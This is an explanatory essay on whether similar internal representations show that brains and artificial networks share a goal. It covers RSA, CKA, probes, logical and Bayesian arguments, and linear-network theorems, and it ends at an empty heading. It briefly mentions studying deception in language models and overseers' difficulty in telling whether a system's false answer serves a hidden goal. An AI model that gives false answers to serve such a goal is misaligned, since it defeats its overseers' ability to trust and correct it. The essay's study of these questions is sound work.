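# Inferring What a Neural System Is For from Its Internal Representations

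## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers often try to work out what a neural system is for from its internal activity. The system may be a region of the brain or an artificial neural network, which is a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths training adjusts. Recordings of activity are plentiful, but they do not show the system's purpose, so researchers have to infer it. They commonly do this using a second system whose goal they already know.

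The neuroscientist Alexander Huth (2026) expressed this inference in symbols in *Interpretability in Neuroscience*, a lecture given on 30 January to UC Berkeley's graduate reading group *AI Interpretability* (2026). A system has an unknown goal G and internal representations R, where a representation is a pattern of activity that carries information about something and that the system can use. Researchers build a second system with a known goal G′ and examine its representations R′. Huth asks whether G must resemble G′ if R resembles R′. His slide writes this as "Does R ≅ R' imply G ≅ G'?" and cites a 2023 article by Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs. The lecture's main example is the claim that the brain's language system has the goal of predicting the next word.

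Neuroscientists need an answer because nobody can look up the brain's goals. They can compare the brain with a network whose goal is known. People who oversee an AI system know what its developers trained it to do and can read its internal activity, but they also need to know what the system is trying to achieve, for instance whether it gave a false answer by mistake or to serve some goal.

### Marr's three levels

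Huth describes the inference as an attempt to "swim upstream" through three levels that the vision researcher David Marr set out. Marr (1982) held that fully understanding a device that processes information requires understanding it at all three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register to show why.

The top level, the computational level, describes what the device does and why. The register performs addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as (3, 4) to 7, regardless of how the numbers are written. The reason it should add is a separate matter and comes from how shoppers should be charged. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods are rung up, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall. Together these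 rules define addition, so a register that multiplied prices would be doing the wrong job, even if it multiplied reliably.

The middle level covers representation and algorithm. The same number is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some operations easy and others awkward. A register that uses Arabic numerals can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors.

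Recordings of neurons, or of the units in a network, provide evidence about the lower two levels. Huth starts from the representations and tries to work up to the top level. Marr mostly recommended the opposite direction. He compared it to understanding how birds fly, which has to start with aerodynamics, because only then does the structure of feathers make sense. Marr also urged "extreme caution" about a shorter step than Huth's, from physiological findings to the algorithms and representations in use, particularly before anyone has a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent.

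Writers disagree about how much Marr's top level contains. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who apply Marr's scheme to AI, say only that the cash register performs addition at this level, which leaves out the shopping rules. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist that this level must also explain why a system computes what it does, and argue that this requires looking outside the mechanism, at the environment. Their example is a brainstem circuit that helps to control eye movements. It receives signals that code the eye's velocity and puts out signals that code its position, so it performs mathematical integration. Integration is appropriate because the distance an eye travels is the integral of its velocity over time, and a circuit that computed anything else would send the eye to the wrong place. That relation is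 a fact about the eye, which lies outside the circuit. In the full sense, a "computational goal" includes both the problem a system solves and why solving that problem is appropriate.

### Four things called a goal

Outside Marr's scheme the word "goal" is looser still. At least four different things go by that name.

- The computed function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a system carries out, whatever its purpose.
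- The training objective is the quantity that learning adjusted an artificial network to improve, such as accuracy at predicting the next word.
- The selected purpose is what evolution or a designer selected the system for.
- A pursued goal is an outcome that a trained agent represents and steers towards. It may differ from the training objective.

The housefly illustrates the difference between the function a system computes and what evolution selected it for. Marr describes work by Werner Reichardt and Tomaso Poggio on the system that turns a fly towards a small moving patch in its field of view. The system uses the angle at which the patch appears, and the speed at which that angle changes, to set the twist that the wings apply to the body. That mapping is the computed function. Its built-in parameters suit another fly a few inches away, so evolution presumably selected it for intercepting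 other flies. The same mapping also sends the fly after a falling leaf, which wastes some energy.

Now suppose an engineer records thousands of these chases and trains a small network to reproduce the turns. If the training works, the network computes the same function as the fly. Its training objective is to minimize the error between its output and the recorded turns, and that error doesn't measure whether anything is caught. The engineer may have built the network to keep a camera pointed at insects in a greenhouse, a purpose no fly's circuit ever had. And perhaps neither the fly nor the network pursues a goal. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly explicitly represents anything about the world around it beyond a few triggers and some angles measured from its own point of view. The network doesn't need to represent a catch as an outcome either, since it only converts angles into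 turns.

In Huth's scheme, G′ is "known" because somebody chose the training objective. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, use "goal" in this sense when they discuss a network that learned to play Atari video games. Critics had complained that the network did not really know what a paddle or a ball was. Hamrick and Mohamed reply that, at the computational level, its goal was to maximise reward in a game, not to learn about objects, and that anyone who wants it to understand objects could add discovering them to the objective. For a brain, G is a computational goal in Marr's sense. Anyone who argues from G to G′, or the reverse, therefore moves between two meanings of "goal" as well as between two systems.

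When people ask what an AI system is for, they often mean its pursued goal. He and colleagues (2024) use deception as an example. Part of studying it is finding which components of a model produce a false statement, or how the model represents the truth. At the computational level, they would ask what function the deception has in the model's behaviour as a whole, and they judged that level relatively unexplored in AI research at the time.

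### Comparing two sets of representations

To say that R resembles R′, researchers need a measure of resemblance. A brain scan may yield a hundred thousand measurements at each moment and a network layer a few thousand, with no predefined match between them. Researchers can fit a mapping from one system to the other, or they can skip the matching and compare how each system arranges the same stimuli relative to one another.

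An encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from features of the stimulus. For the present question, those features are the internal activity of an artificial network that received the same stimulus. In *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024) write the response of a small part of the brain, v, to a stimulus S as an unknown function f_v(S). The encoding model approximates this function by g_v(L(S)), where L turns the stimulus into a list of features and g_v is a weighted sum of them. L can simply assign a 1 to every word that names an action and a 0 to every other word, or it can be a whole layer of a language model.

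*The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) describes the procedure for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. People watch films or listen to stories in the scanner. For each voxel, the researcher fits a separate set of weights with ridge regression, a form of regression that penalises large weights. Because blood flow lags behind the stimulus, the regression includes several copies of the features at different delays. The researcher then predicts the responses to stimuli not used in the fitting and measures the model's encoding performance by comparing the predictions with the recordings, usually by correlation. When performance is reliably above chance, Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude only that some of the information in the features is also present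 in that part of the brain.

No model can reach a perfect score, because the same stimulus does not produce the same recording twice. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* attributes this variation to drifting attention, adaptation in the brain, breathing and scanner noise. An encoding model makes the same prediction at every repetition, so it cannot capture these differences. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could get on the data, and researchers often report performance relative to it. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* divides the correlation by the ceiling and squares the result. A model that correlates at 0.4 with a neuron whose ceiling is 0.5 would score (0.4 / 0.5)² = 0.64, which means it accounts for 64 per cent of the explainable variance.

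Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems without matching their units. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models, and the paper has been cited more than 3,300 times, according to *The topology of representational geometry*. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe three steps in *Representational geometry*. First, researchers record the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes in one system. Next, they calculate how far apart the patterns are for every pair of stimuli and enter the distances in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. Finally, they make the same table for the other system and correlate the two. Both tables have stimuli as their rows and columns, so the systems can have different numbers of units.

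An invented example with three pictures shows the arithmetic. The distance between two patterns here is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of their squared unit-by-unit differences.

| | Brain region (2 neurons) | Network A (3 units) | Network B (2 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity for cat | 4, 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 5, 1 |
| Activity for dog | 4, 6 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Activity for car | 8, 6 | 3, 6, 0 | 1, 1 |
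| Distance cat–dog | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distance dog–car | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Distance cat–car | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing only the rank order of the distances, since a scanner may distort their sizes. In the brain region, the cat and the dog are the closest pair, and the cat and the car are the furthest apart. Network A has the same order, so its rank correlation with the brain region is 1, even though its distances differ and it has an extra unit. In network B, the dog and the car are the closest pair, and the cat and the dog are the furthest apart, so its rank correlation with the brain region is −0.5.

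Three pictures are far too few for a real study. Their three distances have only six possible orders, so shuffling the labels at random would produce a perfect match one time in six. Nili and colleagues' toolbox requires at least 20 stimuli for its label-shuffling test, and they demonstrate it on brain data from 92 images, which give 4,186 pairs. They also estimate a noise ceiling for RSA from the differences between people. Correlating each person's table with the average of everyone's gives an upper bound, which is slightly too high because the average includes that person. Leaving the person out of the average gives a lower bound. Nili and colleagues say that explaining some of the variance in a brain region is "a very low bar" for a model, because many quite different models do so. They advise testing several models against one another and against the ceiling.

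Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that researchers use mostly to compare one artificial network with another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for that job. Let X be a table of activity with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for the second system. Subtract from each column its own mean. Then, in the simplest, linear version,

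CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ turns rows into columns and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator grows when units in one system rise and fall together with units in the other, and the denominator removes the effect of overall scale. Comparing the systems stimulus by stimulus leads to the same number. Each system has a matrix of similarities between stimuli, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two matrices after centring. It runs from 0 to 1. For the cat, dog and car, the brain region scores 0.98 with Network A. With Network B, which treats the dog as more like the car than like the cat, it still scores 0.65.

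These measures can disagree about the same pair of systems because they are sensitive to different changes. Rotating the axes of the activity space or multiplying all the activity by a constant doesn't change CKA, but stretching one direction more than another does. A regression can do that stretching itself, within the limits of the ridge penalty. It may therefore predict the brain well by amplifying a faint feature of the network, while CKA gives the pair a low score because that feature makes up so little of the network's activity. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure unaffected by any reversible linear change gives all representations the same score once they have at least as many independent units as there are stimuli. An ordinary regression with that many independent features perfectly reproduces the data it was fitted to, whichever network the features came from, so encoding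 performance is informative only on new stimuli.

### Probes and interventions

Resemblance between two systems is one kind of evidence about what a system represents. Researchers also examine single systems directly, especially artificial networks in which they can read and change every unit.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activity. In an example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), a probe receives a language model's activity for each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and labels the word's part of speech (determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun). A linear probe can find only what a weighted sum of the activity reveals. A more flexible probe can find more, but with enough training data it may memorise the task on its own, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than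 the network.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four properties that can be confused when a probe succeeds. Activity may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a format that later stages can use, and those stages may actually use it. Signals leaving the retina carry an object's identity, but they need much more processing before a simple readout could extract it. When a rat runs through a maze for food, a linear probe may be able to read the texture of the walls from its neural activity, though texture makes no difference to finding the food.

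To test whether a system uses a pattern, researchers use an intervention, a deliberate change to internal activity, and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. They could alter the pattern for wall texture and watch whether the rat turns differently. They need a prediction because a strong enough change to a pattern may affect behaviour even if the pattern doesn't normally play that role. The Berkeley reading group asked when an intervention supports an explanation and when it is "merely a control knob".

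## What fixes a system's purpose, and what similarity can show about it

Even if systems with the same goal always developed similar representations, it would not follow that systems with similar representations have the same goal. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a street-cleaning lorry also makes the street wet. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often risk making it when they compare artificial networks with brains.

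Guest and Martin rewrote statements from published papers as formal arguments. Let P be "the model correlates with human behaviour or brain recordings" and Q be "the model does what humans do". The papers infer Q from P, which is valid only if P implies Q. Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes this, because of how researchers react when a model fails. If P implied Q, a model that didn't do what humans do could not correlate with human data. But some networks that classify ordinary photographs well will label a panda a gibbon after changes to the image that no person can see. Researchers respond that such a network needs different training or an extra component, not that it never correlated with human data. So they apply the rule only when a model succeeds. Guest and Martin think the defensible rule is that Q implies P, meaning that a model that does what humans do will correlate with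 human data.

Jain and colleagues apply the point to goals. A language model trained to predict the next word may predict brain activity well, and an experimenter may wrongly infer that the brain predicts words too. The same error is familiar from brain imaging, where it is called reverse inference. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* gives the example of a region that becomes active when a person feels fear. Activity in that region is not enough to infer fear, because another experiment shows that the sound of a child laughing also activates it.

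The corrected rule does seem to make negative results informative. If doing what people do guarantees a correlation, then a missing correlation shows that the model does something else. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) extends Guest and Martin's reasoning in this direction. But it is doubtful that sharing a goal guarantees a correlation. In one of Guest and Martin's own examples, two mantelpiece clocks look alike and both tell the time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different mechanisms can do the same job. A mismatch between two systems' representations is therefore evidence against a shared goal but doesn't rule one out.

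### Similarity as evidence

One reply to Guest and Martin is that scientists rarely rely on deduction. A rash that measles usually causes doesn't prove that a patient has measles, but it makes measles more likely. Guest and Martin accept part of this. They say they do not recommend deductive rules for inductive problems, and they note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. An argument from similarity is therefore not bad just because it has that form. Its strength depends on how often systems with different goals are also similar.

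Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact. Let G be the hypothesis that two systems share a goal, and S the finding that their representations are highly similar. Then

P(G | S) = P(S | G) · P(G) / [P(S | G) · P(G) + P(S | not G) · P(not G)]

where P(G) is the probability of a shared goal before the comparison and P(G | S) is its probability afterwards. The other two quantities are the chance of high similarity if the systems share the goal, P(S | G), and the chance if they don't, P(S | not G).

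In an invented example, the prior probability of a shared goal is 0.2, and a shared goal produces high similarity 90 per cent of the time. If rival goals produce high similarity 80 per cent of the time, observing it raises the probability of a shared goal to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 0.22. If they do so 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

| How often rival goals give high similarity | Probability of a shared goal after high similarity | Probability after low similarity |
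|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 |

In the first row, a successful comparison barely changes the prior of 0.2, while a failed one nearly halves it, so Guest and Martin's asymmetry between success and failure holds in a weaker form. The example also shows why a very good match can be poor evidence. A researcher who improves a model's encoding performance but never checks how well models with other goals do has no estimate of P(S | not G). This probability is an average over the rival models, weighted by how plausible each one is, so showing that an implausible rival matches poorly changes it little. Researchers can estimate it for artificial networks by training some on control objectives, and surveys of many networks also provide evidence about it.

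*Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* discusses a real case in which two rival accounts predict the same evidence. When people hear a steady stream of four-word sentences, their brain activity contains rhythms at 1, 2 and 4 cycles per second, which match the rates of sentences, phrases and words. One explanation is that the brain builds a representation of each sentence. Frank and Yang produced the same three rhythms from word2vec, a program that gives every word a fixed list of numbers and has no representation of sentences. Some researchers took this to show that the brain doesn't represent sentences either, though Frank and Yang did not say so. If both accounts predict the rhythms equally well, finding the rhythms should not change the relative probabilities of the two accounts.

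Guest and Martin also object to the probabilistic version, which they hold works only if facts about the world justify the link between model and brain. They use an example from the philosopher John Norton. Someone who measures the melting point of one sample of a chemical element can generalise to every sample, because elements are uniform, but one piece of wax tells them little about other wax, which may be a different mixture. The two inferences have the same form and differ only in the facts about elements and wax. Similarly, the 0.9 and the 80 per cent above would have to come from facts about how goals shape representations in the kind of system under study. For artificial networks, researchers can gather such facts by training more networks. Nobody can evolve a second human brain for a different purpose, so for brains they have to use numbers from artificial networks, which assumes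 that goals shape representations similarly in both.

### One device, two functions

The clocks share a purpose but work differently inside. Two systems can also have the same internal workings but different purposes, which is a bigger problem for inferring goals from representations. One example is a simple electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

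| Input A | Input B | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

A logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if a high voltage counts as 1. The same gate computes OR if a low voltage counts as 1, because its output is low when at least one input is low, and nothing inside the gate makes one reading more correct than the other.

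The ambiguity follows from a common definition of computing. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that a physical system adds if its states follow the rules of addition under some mapping to numbers. The same definition covers AND and OR. It requires only that a suitable mapping exist, and Egan notes that mappings are easy to find.

Imagine the gate in two machines. In a metal press, each input goes high when the operator has a hand on that input's safety button, and a high output lets the press close. Both hands must be out of the way before it closes, so the gate serves as an AND. In a sprinkler system, each input goes low when its detector senses smoke, and a low output opens the water. One detector is enough, so the gate serves as an OR. An engineer who fed the same four voltage patterns to both gates and applied RSA would find a perfect match.

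This particular ambiguity is less serious for a system whose connections to the world are known. Someone who can trace the wires to the buttons or the smoke detectors can tell which reading is useful. Engineers know what the inputs and outputs of a language model stand for, and neuroscientists know that the retina receives light. A region deep inside the brain is harder to interpret, because its inputs come from other regions whose signals also need interpreting. But even when the wires are easy to trace, the evidence they provide comes from outside the gate.

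### What else purpose depends on

The eye-movement circuit that Bechtel and Shagrir describe is a simple case of a purpose that depends on the environment. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, also by Shagrir and Bechtel, describes a harder one, seeing depth with two eyes. The eyes receive slightly different images, and the visual system has to match each element in one image with the element in the other that comes from the same object. If each image has four elements, there are sixteen possible pairs, and only four are correct.

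Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system finds the pairs by computing a function with two constraints. An element in one image may match at most one element in the other, and the difference in position between matched elements must change smoothly almost everywhere. These constraints pick out the right pairs because a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most objects have fairly smooth surfaces. The images alone don't guarantee correct matches. Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world of spiky objects, in which depth jumps almost everywhere. The same computation would not produce correct matches there, so it would be the wrong one for seeing depth. A researcher with only recordings of the circuit could not tell which world it was in.

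They do not require the computation to be optimal. A rough rule of thumb also works for a reason, as long as it captures a real relation between cues and outcomes. They fault Marr for thinking that the relevant facts about the environment are easy to see. Researchers often have to discover these facts by experiment, and sometimes change their minds about what a mechanism does while studying how it works.

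Egan agrees that the environment matters but thinks theorists have more freedom in describing it. Egan holds that the core of a computational theory is the mathematical function a mechanism computes, which is the same wherever the mechanism is. A filter that Marr described in early vision would compute the same function as part of an ear. The brain may subtract one position from another to guide a hand towards a cup, just as a sailor could to plot a course. Egan calls numbers and vectors the mathematical content of the mechanism's states. Descriptions such as "edge" or "position of the hand" are their cognitive content, which theorists assign to show how the computation explains an ability that interests them.

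Egan illustrates this with an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth its states vary with the edges of objects, and theorists say they represent edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of a physical duplicate vary with shadows, which help the animal there see what is where. Someone writing one textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Egan thinks this would be as legitimate as "edge", only less convenient for readers on Earth.

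Shagrir and Bechtel reply that Egan captures what a mechanism computes but neglects why. Egan's account of the theory does include general facts about the environment, such as that sharp changes in light often mark the boundaries of objects, so the disagreement is narrower than their reply suggests. Egan denies that such facts settle a single correct description of what the states represent. On either view, two systems could have identical activity and compute the same function while doing different jobs.

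In *Can Computational Goals Inform Theories of Vision?*, Barton Anderson (2015) points out that Marr's top level is teleological, meaning that it describes what the brain does in terms of purposes. Anderson argues that to justify such a description of vision, researchers must reconstruct what natural selection favoured, not just show a good fit with the present environment. Otherwise they can't separate the abilities that selection shaped from its by-products. Showing that a behaviour would be rational given a certain goal is too easy, because a theorist can usually build a model in which it is.

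Even the broadest claims about what vision is for can be disputed on evolutionary grounds. Marr thought that vision produces a description of the external world. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue from simulated evolutionary games that perception tuned only to fitness routinely outcompetes perception tuned to truth, and that natural selection therefore shapes the senses to guide useful behaviour. Recordings from the visual system, however detailed, would not show whether evolution had tuned it to truth or only to fitness.

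Accounts that base a system's purpose on natural selection alone have difficulty with reading. Writing is too recent for a part of the brain to have evolved for it, yet it seems odd to call a skilled reader's word recognition a by-product with no purpose of its own. Nicholas Shea's (2018) account of task functions covers such cases. As Burnston explains in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Shea holds that a system has a task function when it has developed a structure that lets it produce beneficial outcomes stably and robustly in the relevant circumstances. The function can come from natural selection, a designer's intention, or a history of learning, including very recent learning. A child who learns to read through practice and correction would therefore acquire a new task function.

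This account suits artificial networks well because their training history is recorded. It implies that a network's training objective is relevant to its purpose but not identical to it, since the designer's intention also counts. To apply the account to a brain, researchers would need to know what evolution and learning had rewarded, and the brain's present activity is at best indirect evidence of that.

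Shea also claims that distinct parts of the system must carry distinct contents, and that their interactions must carry out the steps of an algorithm suited to the task. Burnston accepts the task functions but rejects this claim. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to several features of a task at once, and the pattern across the whole population is more informative than any part of it. If Burnston is right, researchers can't work out a system's algorithm, let alone its purpose, by labelling its parts one at a time.

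Love (2015), in *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, argues that the top level has too few constraints. When a theory that assumes rational behaviour fails to fit the data, the theorist can change the assumed environment or goal until it fits. Love prefers to start with a model of the algorithm, without settling the system's purpose first, and work down to brain data and up to possible goals.

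One of Love's examples is a model of how people learn categories. Volunteers learned a rule that sorted most items correctly, along with a few exceptions. The researchers fitted the model to the volunteers' choices, then measured how strongly it recognised the item on each trial and how much it corrected itself after feedback. Both quantities tracked activity in the medial temporal lobes, a part of the brain involved in memory, so behaviour and brain recordings constrained the same model. But an algorithm that passes such tests may still suit several goals, as the gate suits both the press and the sprinkler. Zednik, in *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the reverse problem, that many algorithms can compute any one function.

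### Whether anyone can measure a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the doubts further and apply them to the goals that AI systems pursue. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the framework the observer chose.

Rajcic and Søgaard first examine a behavioural definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for this goal" predicts its behaviour. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard then remove the cheese. Every route is now equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. They also ask which goal the mouse has when there is cheese. It might want this piece or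 any piece, and it might want it now or be content to wait. An observer can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide where to stop. If there is a second mouse, each animal's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

They argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour and part of the goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow need not represent cheese. To support this argument, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

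That experiment is weak support for such a general conclusion. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour, and a probe has to learn which differences matter. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of probe may explain the failure, though a linear and a non-linear one both failed. The probes were also given the networks' weights, and activity in response to inputs might have been easier to classify. A network that sorts data points into two groups isn't steering towards an outcome, so the tasks test whether a probe can recover a training objective but provide little evidence about whether it can identify goals that a network pursues.

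The conceptual argument is stronger, but one natural reply is that observers can rank goal attributions by how well they predict behaviour in new conditions. Suppose a mouse has always found yellow cheese in the far corner of its maze. "It wants cheese", "it wants yellow things" and "it goes to the far corner" all fit its behaviour perfectly. If an experimenter then puts white cheese in one corner and a yellow block in another, and leaves the far corner empty, the three attributions predict different destinations, and the mouse's choices over repeated trials will favour one of them. The cheese hypothesis predicts nothing in particular in a maze without cheese, so the remedy is to test the mouse somewhere else.

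Such a ranking is objective in the ordinary sense that two observers who test the same attributions under the same conditions should reach the same order, whatever they hoped to find. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching how behaviour unfolds in realistic simulations under varying constraints, which would supply much of the necessary evidence. They also accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

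Their argument still limits what a ranking can achieve. The observer chooses the candidates, so the true goal may not be on the list. A failure can also have more than one explanation. A mouse that ignores the white cheese may not want it, or may not be able to smell it. Everitt and colleagues, whose work Rajcic and Søgaard discuss, address this by measuring what a system can do before asking whether it uses those abilities for a given goal. Predictive success also does not show what evolution selected. "It turns towards small moving patches" predicts the behaviour of the housefly that chases leaves better than "it intercepts other flies", the purpose that selection presumably favoured.

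If two proposed goals predict the same behavior in every condition tested, an observer cannot tell which is correct by running more trials in those conditions. With a powerful AI system, there may be no safe way to create a condition in which the predictions differ. Internal activity could distinguish the goals, but only if they would affect it differently.

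## Mathematical results on when representation constrains function

The function a system computes is easier to write as an equation than its purpose. For very simple artificial networks, researchers can therefore work out exactly which internal representations are compatible with a given function, and vice versa. If networks with identical representations can compute different functions, then similar representations aren't enough to show that two systems do the same thing, let alone that they serve the same purpose.

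Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, solved this problem for two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of input weights W₁ to get the hidden activity W₁x. It then multiplies the hidden activity by a table of readout weights W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. These networks have little practical use because a single table of weights could compute the same output, but they have a hidden layer and can be analyzed exactly.

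### One function, many hidden layers

Let Q be any square matrix that has an inverse, Q⁻¹. Replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

but the hidden activity changes from W₁x to QW₁x.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output is enough to show the effect. Suppose W₁ is the identity matrix, which copies the input into the hidden layer, and W₂ is [1 1], which adds the two hidden units. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both give an output of 1. If we transform the hidden layer by Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row, the inverse Q⁻¹ is [[1, −1], [0, 1]]. The new readout W₂Q⁻¹ is therefore [1 0], which uses only the first hidden unit. The input (0, 1) now produces the hidden pattern (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), but both inputs still give an output of 1.

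Braun and colleagues describe a hidden layer by its similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the hidden patterns for every pair of inputs. The change turns this matrix from [[1, 0], [0, 1]] into [[1, 1], [1, 2]].

Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden activity and compute different functions. Replacing the original network's readout [1 1] with [1 −1], which subtracts the second unit from the first, changes the outputs to 1 and −1 but leaves the hidden layer unchanged.

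| | Hidden patterns for (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Readout | Outputs | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | [1 1] | 1 and 1 | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |
| After applying Q | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | [1 0] | 1 and 1 | [[1, 1], [1, 2]] |
| Original hidden layer, new readout | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | [1 −1] | 1 and −1 | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] |

Larger networks have far more freedom in how they represent a task. Braun and colleagues found weights that let a network perfectly link items to their places in a hierarchy while its hidden-layer patterns, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

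They also tested how this freedom affects standard comparisons by letting networks drift at random among weights that solved their tasks perfectly. They then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Pairs that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs that computed different functions. The scores depended much more on how the networks used their weights. RSA scores also rose and fell unpredictably during the drift, even between two networks whose outputs never changed.

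These results show only what is possible. Braun and colleagues put no condition on how a network got its weights, and ordinary training may never produce a network like the elephant example.

### When the task fixes the representation

Braun and colleagues sorted the solutions into four classes by what each keeps as small as possible while still fitting the training data. Here, the size of a table of numbers is the sum of its squared entries.

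| Class of solution | What it keeps small | Does the task fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing further | No |
| Least-squares | The overall map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity plus readout weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Input weights plus readout weights | Yes |

In the general and least-squares classes, the similarity matrix is non-identifiable, meaning that many different matrices fit the same function equally well. In the two minimum-norm classes, networks can still differ by a rotation or reflection of their hidden activity, but this doesn't change the matrix. Braun and colleagues call representations in the first two classes task-agnostic and those in the minimum-norm classes task-specific.

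In the small network above, minimizing the combined size of the hidden activity and readout weights removes that freedom. The original version has hidden activity of size 2 and readout weights of size 2, for a total of 4. Applying Q changes the sizes to 3 and 1, which leaves the total at 4. The smallest possible total is about 2.83. One network that achieves it gives both inputs the hidden pattern (0.84, 0) and has the readout [1.19 0]. Both inputs require the same output, so distinguishing them would only increase the total, and every entry of the network's similarity matrix is 0.71. For the function that subtracts, a network with the smallest total has 0.71 on the diagonal and −0.71 elsewhere. Comparing hidden layers therefore distinguishes adding from subtracting when both networks minimize the total.

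Even then, the two minimum-norm classes usually have different matrices. In the hierarchy task, the matrix for minimum representation-norm solutions reflects only the hierarchy, while the matrix for minimum weight-norm solutions also reflects the input statistics. Two networks can therefore compute the same function using task-specific representations that match imperfectly.

Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a system towards a task-specific representation. Requiring robustness to input noise does not, because the noise passes through both layers and its effect on the output depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same in the original network and the version with Q applied. Requiring low error on new data does not either, because the outputs also depend only on this product.

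Noise in the weights themselves is different. An error in an input weight reaches the output multiplied by the readout weights, so large readout weights make it worse. An error in a readout weight reaches the output multiplied by the hidden activity, so strong hidden activity makes it worse. With the noise in each layer suitably scaled, the expected error over P inputs is

(1/2P) · (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c)

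where X is the table of inputs, ‖ ‖² is the size defined above and c is a constant that does not depend on the noise. Apart from the constant, this is the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions keep small. A linear network that is as robust as possible to errors in its weights therefore has a similarity matrix that the task fixes.

Synapses fluctuate, so brains plausibly face this pressure. But robustness competes with other demands, and the theorem covers only networks that are as robust as possible. Braun and colleagues say that assuming function and representation are linked requires a specific justification.

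### How far this extends to nonlinear networks

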